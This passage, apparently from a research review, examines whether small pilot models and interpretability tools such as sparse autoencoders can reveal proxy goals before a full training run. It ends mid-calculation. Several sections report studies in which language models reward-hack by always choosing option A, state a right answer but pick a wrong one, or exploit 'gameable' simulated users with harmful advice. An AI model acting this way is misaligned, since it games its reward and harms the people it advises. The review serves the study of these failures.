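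Marks had in mind cases where such data may be very hard to get. For example, a model might be reporting either what it believes or what it thinks its human overseer believes. If the two always agree in the available data, no label distinguishes them, but the model's internal features might. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Another participant doubted that such data would often be hard to get if developers put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability.

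Discovering proxies is the most useful part of SHIFT for pilot inspection. Removing a known proxy without new data is the least useful, because a game designer who knows about the proxy can usually move the coin. Bias in Bios is weak evidence that SHIFT can discover proxies, because the researchers built the gender correlation into the data themselves. Still, gender would have been hard to miss for someone reading through Pythia's 67 features. The experiment therefore suggests that a dominant proxy can show up in a short ranked list if the autoencoder represents it separately and a person can recognize it.

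The autoencoders could represent gender separately partly because they, like the language model, had been trained on general text, where "she" occurs in all sorts of contexts. Only the small classifier on top was trained on data in which every nurse was a woman. A CoinRun pilot has no such general training. Both the agent and its autoencoder would learn from levels with the coin at the end, so little in their training would push them to represent the coin and the end of the level separately.

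A standard benchmark based on SHIFT does not test discovery either, because someone must know the proxy and have labels for it before the search begins. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the benchmark as training a probe on the spurious label, then removing the features that contribute most to that probe. The score is the share of lost accuracy that removing them recovers.

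The benchmark is also a poor guide to which autoencoder to use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that when the benchmark removed ten features, the usual setting, the scores of two of four autoencoders fell during training. When it removed many more, its scores on synthetic data were negatively correlated with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true features.

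### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a model that has already learned the proxy, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to keep the model from learning it. The researchers use sparse autoencoders or other tools to find directions in a language model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts, and remove those directions throughout fine-tuning.

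The removal uses the same projection P as the buzzsaw edits in CoinRun. A later layer with weights w receives Ph instead of the activations h and computes w · Ph. The part of w along the unwanted direction v has no effect on this result, so the gradient along v is zero and training does not strengthen the layer's use of the concept.

One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the fine-tuning task.

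This could be useful when a pilot reveals a proxy but the designer cannot build levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, because the designer could block the concept in the full run instead. But a direction found in one network has no fixed meaning in another that starts from different random weights. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the language model has its features before the run begins. An agent trained from scratch starts without them, so the designer would have to find the direction again in an early checkpoint of the full run and keep checking that its meaning had not changed.

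### Negative results

Other practical tests of sparse autoencoders have been less encouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on the activations of language models for 113 tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They tested whether adding classifiers built on sparse features to a range of ordinary methods improved results. When they used validation data to choose a method for each task, they selected sparse features in 14 of the 113 tasks, but overall performance fell slightly. Sparse features also did not help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the classifiers based on sparse features often did worse than ordinary ones.

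Spurious features may have been one reason for this. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight main features for each of three tasks and another rank them by relevance. In the task of recognizing the phrase "living room", the lowest-ranked feature concerned objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature improved the AUC by 0.024 in this task and 0.052 in another. (AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a positive example a higher score than a negative one.) In the third task, recognizing politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that the classifier needed all eight features.

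Sparse features also seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations in the datasets, but simple baselines did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which an apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard on the alternative.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

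Marks objected that these tests don't show whether an autoencoder has found the right concepts, because even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier that picks a few features automatically. He thought a fairer test was to have people exclude features they understand to be irrelevant, as in SHIFT. A member of the DeepMind team replied that many failures together had caused the loss of confidence, and that the good applications were mostly in discovery and generating hypotheses. Those applications are more or less what a pilot inspector wants, though Marks and the DeepMind researcher disagree about how valuable discovery is.

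It is hard to check whether a dictionary contains the features that a network uses, because nobody knows the true list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

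This bias may do less harm in the search for a proxy, because a proxy must be common in training to be worth learning. More worryingly, Korznikov and colleagues found in the same study that autoencoders trained on real language models scored about as well when some of the autoencoders' components were kept random or close to random. On a scale from 0 to 1, these scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. A feature with a clear label may therefore be weak evidence of how the network divides up its computation.

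### Ablation as repair and as a test

Marks and colleagues ablated features to repair the classifier they had inspected. A designer usually has no reason to repair a pilot, because the full run will replace it. But before spending effort on a new environment, the designer can ablate a suspect feature to test whether the pilot relies on it.

Removing features can show that a model uses a proxy even when it doesn't repair the model. A repair has to remove nearly all of the model's information about the proxy, including whatever the autoencoder missed, while a test only has to remove enough to cause a specific change in behaviour. Removing the ten embedding features from Pythia would have been a convincing test for gender, even though it left more than a quarter of the worst group misclassified.

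Until a feature's effects are tested, its label only describes when the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which changing a feature had effects that its examples did not predict, or even the opposite of the intended effect. Researchers who rely on examples can also miss features that do produce the effect they are looking for.

An ablation test also needs a control, because removing a feature may simply damage the network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks for this with ablation specificity, which is the change in the targeted output divided by the average change in all the others. If removing a feature reduces the targeted output by 0.8 and shifts the others by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 8. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed the targeted output about as much as the others, as general damage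 would.

Errors in the test can also hide a real effect. When the researchers first tried to strengthen features in a small test model, their program treated each learned direction as if it pointed the same way as the true one. For a feature whose learned direction was reversed, the program pushed the output below zero, where the model cut it off, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

On ordinary CoinRun levels, removing a merged feature for the coin and the wall might well change the agent's behaviour, but this would not show which of the two the agent was pursuing. Levels with the coin elsewhere could show this, but the designer could then simply watch where the agent went. Ablation is most useful when nobody can build such levels and the autoencoder has still learned separate features for the coin and the wall.

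### Sparse features in agents

No one appears to have published a case of using a sparse autoencoder to find a proxy goal in a reinforcement learning agent and then ablating it. The closest work applies sparse autoencoders to agents without looking for a proxy.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a small network that learned to sort objects into four buckets, first by imitating scripted moves and then through reinforcement learning. One of two hidden rules assigned each shape to a bucket, and the agent had to infer the rule from whether the game accepted its moves. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the finished agent's activations, with an added loss term that rewarded features for predicting the agent's choices. This term may be useful for pilots because it favours features related to behaviour.

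Some features matched parts of the agent's strategy. One was active at the start of an episode when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. If the game rejected the guess, the agent switched to the other rule. For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues also selected the features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that the shape or bucket was present in at least 80% of the cases where the feature was active. Together, these features covered an average of 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, and all of those involving a given bucket.

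The objects also had colours and positions, which did not matter under either rule. But Tan and colleagues scored only shapes and buckets, so their measure would not have shown whether the agent also relied on colour. They did not ablate any features.

Interventions on robot policies provide more evidence, though these policies learn largely by imitating demonstrations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes setting features to zero while policies controlled a robot. In the OpenVLA policy, three features accounted for nearly all of the resulting drop in success. However, removing features selected for one task reduced success on other tasks nearly as much. The features seemed to be involved in handling objects generally, so the drop in success did not confirm their specific labels.

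The features may also be memorized. In earlier work, Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten sparse features of robot policies as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low share of general features partly to how Swann and colleagues built their autoencoders and labelled the features. They averaged the activations for each camera frame into a single vector, and a person named each feature from the episodes where it was active.

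Ahmed and colleagues instead separately encode the activations at each position in the network's input and output. They name features by a fixed rule. The name must be true almost every time the feature is active, the feature must be active in enough of the cases where the name applies, and both conditions must also hold in episodes not used to choose the name. They found many general features this way.

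Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether these features influenced the policy's actions by holding one at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 types of motion in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of equal strength did not steer the arm. The researchers did not try to repair the policy with these interventions.

A designer could use the same checks on a pilot to avoid labels that fit only a few memorized levels. But the labels come from a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", that Ahmed and colleagues fixed before looking at any activations. A feature for a proxy missing from that list would either stay unlabeled or get the label of something that usually occurs with the proxy.

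## Whether small models learn the same proxies as large ones

Finding a proxy feature in a pilot is useful only if the fully trained model also relies on it. Three things might carry over from a small model to a large one: which proxies the model adopts, how those proxies rank, and how strongly it relies on each.

Suppose a pilot follows the end wall instead of the coin in 80% of test levels, and follows a certain background colour in 30%. If the full run's rates are 60% and 20%, adoption and ranking have carried over but strength has not. If they are 20% and 60%, the full run has adopted both proxies but their ranking has reversed. A designer who can randomize both factors needs only adoption to carry over. Ranking matters if the designer can make only one change, and strength matters if only a strong proxy would justify the change.

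### Losses that rise and fall together

Developers of language models already use small models to predict how a change in training data will affect a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how reliable these predictions are in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained small models and a reference model with 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four selected by automatic methods. They then measured every model's loss on six test sets, where a lower loss means the model predicts text better.

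Training sets that gave a small model a low loss usually gave the reference model a low loss too. This was true even of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute. It also held on two tasks where some small models did no better than guessing. So a pilot may provide information about the training data before it performs the task well, although the tree-chopping agent described earlier had to become skilled before its greedy behavior appeared.

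The link weakened for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute. Their losses still tracked the reference model's on four test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, both sets of questions and answers. These comparisons use average losses. On individual examples, losses matched well for the great majority of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, but less well for SQuAD.

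A high correlation between small and large models' results is little evidence that an effect is equally strong in both, because correlation ignores the size of the changes. Suppose three training sets give a small model losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 and a large model losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. The correlation is perfect, but better data lowers the large model's loss only a quarter as much.

It also doesn't show that the models use the same features. For example, ten sets of CoinRun levels might differ in number and variety but always have the coin at the far right. A small agent that seeks the coin and a large agent that just runs right would both do better on new levels of this kind after training on the larger, more varied sets. Their scores would rise and fall together, and only levels with the coin elsewhere would reveal the difference. Khaddaj and colleagues compared losses, not internal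 features, and did not design their test sets to separate a proxy from an intended goal.

Their results are more relevant to a later step, when a designer tests a change in training data on the pilot and hopes it will work in the full run. In one experiment, they used small models to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data beat random data on both tasks, whatever the size of the small model, though the advantage shrank once the small models used about a quarter of the reference model's compute. A designer could adapt the method to proxies by varying the share of levels with a moved coin and checking whether small and large agents improve together on those levels.

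### The same fine-tuning data at three sizes

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, using data that developers assemble from many collections. Each collection teaches some intended behaviour but may also contain accidental patterns. For example, the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data for Tülu 3, an open family of models from the institute Ai2, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single set of coding problems. One Tülu 3 model learned to answer formally worded questions with unrequested code.

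Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. To measure how strongly a model had learned an accidental pattern, Murray and colleagues added the suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and recorded how much more often the behaviour occurred. They compared the three sizes on three patterns:

- very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
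- code without any introduction after the phrase "Write a Python function"
- a particular format for mathematical solutions when the question included a character's backstory

All three models had learned all three patterns. The smallest overfit to them most consistently, but Murray and colleagues saw no other clear trend with size. This is encouraging for pilot inspection, since a proxy is easier to notice in a small model that exaggerates it.

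However, three patterns are a small sample. The project also used the 8-billion-parameter model as its testbed, so the comparison was less likely to include patterns that only the larger models learned. The models had been pretrained on huge amounts of text, so they already had features for Malay and Python before fine-tuning. An agent trained from scratch has to learn its features during the run, and a small network may not learn the same ones as a large one.

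### Predictive features and available features

One reason for networks to differ is that they do not choose features by usefulness alone. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in training. If the answer y is either +1 or −1 and the feature has the value z, its predictivity is

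ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. A feature is more available if its signal is larger or appears in more places, and less available if the network must undo a complicated transformation to recover it.

Hermann and colleagues created artificial data with a core feature that was 90% predictive and a shortcut that was usually less predictive but more available. They scored each trained network's reliance on a scale from −1, for using only the core feature, to +1, for using only the shortcut. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so the team defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier. If the network scores 0.4 and the best classifier −0.1, the bias is 0.5.

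When the shortcut was available enough, networks preferred it to the more predictive core feature. In one set of tests, the shortcut was 85% predictive and its signal was 64 times as large as the core feature's. This bias toward the shortcut increased with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear layers than in purely linear ones.

The researchers derived a rule for this trade-off in a very wide two-layer network, using several approximations. If a is the size of a feature's signal and μ is the distance of its average from zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Predictivity ρ determines μ through ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.90 gives μ = 1.28, and 0.85 gives μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature when that feature's signal is more than about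 1.24 times as large. In a linear network, signal size does not affect this comparison.

The same preference appeared with images. A standard image classifier, ResNet-18, relied too much on the larger of two coloured shapes even when its colour was the less reliable clue. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the end of the level are equally predictive, so availability may determine which one an agent follows.

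If depth has the same effect in agents, a shallow pilot agent could rely less on a proxy than the deeper agent in the full run will. Removing layers to make a pilot easier to interpret, as Hilton and colleagues did with their CoinRun agent, may also change which features it relies on.

This seems to conflict with Tülu 3, where the smallest model was the most overfit. But Hermann and colleagues varied depth in networks trained from scratch, while the Tülu models were all pretrained on text and differ in both width and depth. Both the intended feature and the shortcut may be easier to extract in a larger pretrained model. Neither result supports a general rule that size makes proxies stronger or weaker.

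Brown and Young estimated something similar to availability for their maze agents. They gave each colour and shape a salience, which describes how quickly training on an object with that feature makes the agent value it. In a simplified version of their model, where features do not affect one another and all values start at zero, the value of a new object relative to the training goal is

(sum of s² over shared features) / (sum of s² over the goal's features)

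Here s is a feature's salience. Suppose the goal is a red cross, and the cross shape has a salience of 2 while red has a salience of 1. A blue cross then has 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring has 1/5, so the agent prefers the blue cross. If a larger network had these saliences swapped, it would prefer the red ring after the same training.

Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained on one goal, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. So the ranking of features is regular enough to predict, at least within one design. All 298 agents had the same architecture, with 4.8 million parameters, and each combination of training stages had only one random seed. Fitting the saliences separately to a small and a large network would test whether the ranking carries over between sizes.

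### Size in vision-language models

Pretrained models that answer questions about images also show no consistent benefit from size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 spurious correlations that had misled such models. For example, a model might assume that a person holding ski poles is skiing when the person is only walking. Each correlation comes with one original image and ten synthetic ones, and the researchers added ordinary questions for comparison. The table shows the two model families they tested at two sizes.

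| Correct answers (%) | Original images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions but worse on the misleading images. But on the original images, the Llama models differ by only eight questions out of 124, and the Qwen models by five.

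The low scores on the original images are partly due to how Yang and colleagues chose the images. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept a correlation only if the misleading feature reduced accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in one of three strong models, so the collection is a poor guide to how often such errors occur. A small and a large model with the same score may also have learned different proxies, because each can fail on 62% of the images without failing on the same ones.

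### Reinforcement learning at several sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early warning about model size in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In a traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the passengers stuck.

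Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes like this one with four of their nine flawed rewards. A pilot below the threshold would not have shown the problem. But the reward here was wrong, and the larger agents were better at earning what the designer had specified. These jumps therefore do not show that larger networks choose different proxies when the reward is correct.

A closer test uses language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the right answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them by solving the problems or by always picking A. The researchers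 then tested the models on 135 questions with the answers shuffled.

Smaller models often adopted the proxy. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model picked A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of answers right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems. But after the same training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model picked A 94% of the time, so larger size did not prevent this in every model family.

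Some models worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong option, usually A. The table shows how often this happened, as judged by another language model and averaged over the available seeds.

| Qwen2.5 model | Trained on shuffled answers (%) | Trained with the answer always at A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 21.7 | 17.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| 3 billion | 5.7 | 65.9 |
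| 7 billion | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| 14 billion | 2.5 | 5.4 |

The effect is largest in the mid-sized models. The smallest model probably reached too few right answers for the training to separate its reasoning from its choices, and the largest models usually acted on their reasoning. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave lower figures and found the largest effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it also showed little effect at 7 and 14 billion.

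If the 3-billion model were the pilot for the 14-billion one, inspection would produce a false alarm. That would do little harm here, since shuffling the answers is easy. Using a Qwen model as the pilot for a Llama model of similar size would be riskier, because the Llama model could learn the proxy even if inspection found no sign of it in the Qwen pilot.

The direction of the size effect can also depend on the environment. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models, again with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they could reward advice that would harm them. This reward was flawed too, but a model could also earn a high reward from these users with safe answers. The researchers measured how much more a model exploited gameable users than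 the others.

In an environment where the model acted as a life coach, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). In an environment about risky decisions and another about politics, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72). Further tests traced the reversal to features of the environments, such as the role given to the model and whether it had to infer from a user's writing that the user was gameable. A size trend measured in one environment could therefore reverse in another.

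Even in the life-coach environment, one model did not follow the trend. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of training, then came to exploit more than the two smallest models in its family. An inspection halfway through training would have missed this increase, and pilots cut short to save compute have the same problem.

A remedy that works on a small model can also fail on a large one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes tests of training that rewards consistent answers on models with various known flaws. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in the reward, in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, it did so in none of ten runs, and reward hacking increased on average. However, it reduced reliance on spurious correlations more consistently at the larger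 size. A designer who tests a fix on a pilot would need to check it again early in the full run.

No published study seems to have trained game or maze agents from scratch with networks of several sizes, given them a correct reward that fits more than one goal, and then measured which goal each pursues. Researchers have varied network size for other purposes. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), for example, reports that four-layer networks reached only the nearest goal in a U-shaped maze, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest. This difference in skill would complicate a comparison of goals, because an agent that cannot reach either of two objects reveals no preference between them.

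The small maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built would make the experiment practical. Each of their agents took 40 GPU minutes to train, so training 100 agents at each of four sizes would take about 270 GPU hours, plus the extra compute for the larger networks.

### How many pilots to train

Such an experiment would need many agents per size because training can produce different proxies even when only the random seed changes. The general problem is older than the work on agents. D'Amour and colleagues, cited by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, retrained models in several fields with different seeds and found that the models scored the same on ordinary tests but differed on new kinds of data. They called this underspecification because the training procedure does not determine which of many equally good solutions will result. Sellam and colleagues found similar variation in language models in 2021.

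Five pilot agents trained with different seeds may agree on one test and still have different proxies. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the original large-maze experiment with several seeds, the agents reliably chose the yellow gem over the red line. Most agents did the same in the small maze, and the split between seeds described earlier became clear only with a green line.

The maze backgrounds also affected the split. With plain black backgrounds in training and testing, about as many agents preferred a red line as a green one, and many had no strong preference. With textured backgrounds, far fewer agents chose the red line over the gem. The researchers think the textures made some colour channels more useful than others. So a pilot with simplified graphics can produce a different mix of proxies from the full run, even when the graphics are irrelevant to the goal.

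Seeds can also affect whether a proxy appears during training. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of cheese placement and discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts. In one combination, some agents went through a stage of heading for the corner before they learned to find the cheese, and others did not. In two other combinations, no agent went through that stage. In the multiple-choice experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that both the timing and the strength of the shift to option A varied between seeds.

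If a proportion p of seeds adopt a proxy, the probability that n independent pilots all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.3, the probability that none of five pilots learns the proxy is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, and for ten pilots it is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. To have a 95% chance of seeing a proxy, a designer needs nine pilots if 30% of seeds learn it and 59 if 5% do. Only one agent in 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and a designer would need about 1,500 pilots to have the same chance of seeing a preference that rare.

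These figures assume that inspection always finds a proxy that is present. If it succeeds only half the time, the effective p falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the probability of missing the proxy in all five pilots is 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. Improving the inspection can therefore help as much as training more pilots.

Clean results also leave considerable uncertainty. If five pilots show no proxy, the adoption rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. After ten clean pilots, the limit is still 26%. The full run is a single draw, so a proxy found in three of ten pilots may well not appear in it, but randomizing the factor is still worthwhile if it takes little effort.

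The calculation also assumes that the full run comes from the same distribution as the pilots. Running more seeds at the pilot's size cannot correct for a difference in size. A designer with enough compute for ten pilots might train some of them with larger networks to see whether the adoption rate changes. Even if the rate stays the same across the pilots, it could still jump at a larger size, as behavior did in the traffic simulation once networks passed a threshold.

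## Whether early training predicts the final proxy

A pilot stopped early can have the same network as the full run, but inspecting it reveals only what the agent learns in the opening stage of training, and a proxy found there may not last. The evidence suggests that whether it lasts depends mostly on the training levels. An early proxy tends to fade if following it lowers reward on some levels, and it can survive later training if there are no such levels.

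### Shortcuts in the first epochs

Image classifiers often pick up shortcuts within the first one or two passes through the training data. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) detected such shortcuts by measuring how many layers a network needs to classify each image. They took this measure, called prediction depth, from Baldock and colleagues (2021).

To compute prediction depth, a researcher records the network's activations at every layer for a sample of training images. For a new image, the researcher finds the sample images with the most similar activations at each layer and takes their most common label. The prediction depth is the first layer from which that label stays the same. If the labels at layers 1 to 6 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, the depth is 4.

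Murali and colleagues argued that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the intended one. To test this, they stacked two images, one above the other. Both images predicted the label perfectly, but the bottom one was the intended feature and the top one was spurious. After training, they blanked out the top image and measured the network's accuracy, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

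| Top image (mean depth) | Bottom image (mean depth) | Accuracy with top image blank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8 |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5 |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5 |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.8 |

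The networks ignored the top image when it was harder and relied on it when it was easier. The result in the last row is less clear because accuracy varied widely across the four runs.

A more realistic case involved chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in the image is a clue to the diagnosis, but it does not help find patients who still need treatment. After one epoch, the prediction depths already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, which hardly changed afterwards. Saliency maps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The trained network separated sick from healthy patients with an AUC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not. The usual plots of accuracy and AUC during training did not reveal this problem.

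In the other datasets with spurious features, a suspicious peak was visible by the second epoch. But a peak in the early layers is suspicious only if the task should be hard. Diagnosing a collapsed lung is difficult even for radiologists, so a network that can do it in four layers is probably using a spurious feature.

The method is also better at finding easy shortcuts than hard ones. Early in training, many X-rays had no clear prediction depth because the votes were nearly tied. Later in training, these images had a prediction depth of layer 88. A shortcut that takes many layers to detect would probably also appear at that layer, late in training and mixed with the intended features.

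### How a shortcut can lose its lead

An early shortcut does not always stay dominant. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the class 90% of the time. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digits themselves became the dominant feature only later.

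Colour had an early advantage because it accounted for about 25% of the variation in the pixels, compared with 17% for the digit class. Li and colleagues argue that during training, a network responds first to the directions in which its data vary most.

To explain what happens next, they model training as a game in which each image is a player with two strategies, pushing the network's weights towards using colour or the digit. An image's payoff is the fall in its own error after an update, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more images.

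In their simulation, the colour part of the network starts with a training strength of 0.4 and the digit part with 0.02. Another constant, γ, sets how much each strategy affects the other part of the network. With γ = 0.5, their formula gives these payoffs:

| Strategy of the image | Update favours the digit | Update favours colour |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.59 |

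Each image would gain most if all of them used the digit. But if only half do, the digit strategy earns an average of 0.30 and the colour strategy 0.44, so the colour strategy spreads. The digit strategy does better only when more than about 57% of images use it.

When every update uses the whole dataset, the theory predicts that the colour strategy will win. With small random batches, the digit strategy can spread from a small minority, because a batch may by chance consist entirely of images that use the digit. These images earn 1.18, while images in all-colour batches earn 0.59.

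An experiment showed the same pattern. Both kinds of training reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The gradients from individual images still fell into two groups by colour after training on the whole dataset at once, but grouped by digit class after training in batches of 128. Accuracy on ordinary test images differed little (97.1% and 98.1%).

If this carries over to agents, a pilot whose batch size differs from the full run's could also differ in which shortcuts it keeps. Noise in the data matters too, since adding random noise to the images helped colour stay dominant.

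The theory assumes that separate groups of neurons respond to the two features. Li and colleagues found some support for this in a small network, where three neurons in the last hidden layer responded to the digit and one to colour. Neurons in larger networks may not separate the features as clearly. The experiment also included many images whose colour indicated the wrong class. If colour and class had always matched, the network could have fit every training label using colour alone.

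### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues varied the share of such exceptions for an agent, a mouse that moves around an open 11 by 11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes. The cheese is in the top left corner in a share 1 − α of episodes and can be anywhere in the remaining share α.

Because there were only 14,520 possible states, the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly. Regret is the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average.

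At α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had already found that an agent trained this way goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. At α = 1, the cheese is no more likely to be in the corner than in any other cell, and the agent never learns to favor the corner.

In between, the agent can go through the three stages described earlier: drifting up and left, heading for the corner, and going straight to the cheese. In the second stage, it misses any cheese below it or to its right. The clearest example had α = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner by rule in 40% of episodes, although the figure in the published plot's caption is about a third.

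The first two stages were long, and the changes between stages were fairly sudden. During the second stage, the reward had stopped rising and the agent was moving purposefully, so a designer might easily have thought it was fully trained. Elliott and colleagues note that stopping this run after about 2,000 updates would have left an agent misaligned with its designer's likely intention.

The timing also depended on the discount rate, again written γ but unrelated to the constant in the colour game. The researchers converted it into an effective planning horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), and fitted a formula for the number of updates before the agent moved from the first stage to the second:

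updates = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h

The formula fitted the runs to within about 9%. With α = 0.5, raising the discount rate from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 50 to 100 steps, and the change happens after about 1,670 updates instead of about 920. A pilot with a shorter horizon than the full run could therefore be at a different stage after the same number of updates.

### Regret against complexity

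To explain the order of the stages, Elliott and colleagues extended singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning favours some solutions over others, to reinforcement learning. In their theory, a policy's regret and complexity determine whether a learner favours it.

Complexity here means the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely the network's weights must be set to keep regret low. Around a given solution, some weight settings have regret within a small tolerance of the solution's regret. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as the tolerance raised to the power λ. Halving the tolerance cuts the volume by a factor of about 1,000 if λ = 10 and about a million if λ = 20. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby weight settings do almost equally well.

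The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and shifts it towards those with low regret as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

F = nG + λ log n

where G is the regret and log is the natural logarithm. The regret term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows much more slowly. A simple policy with high regret can therefore lead at first and lose later.

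Suppose the better policy has δG less regret than the simpler one but δλ more complexity. The two are level when n × δG = δλ × log n, so the switch comes at the number of episodes n* that satisfies

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

For example, let δλ = 20 and δG = 0.01:

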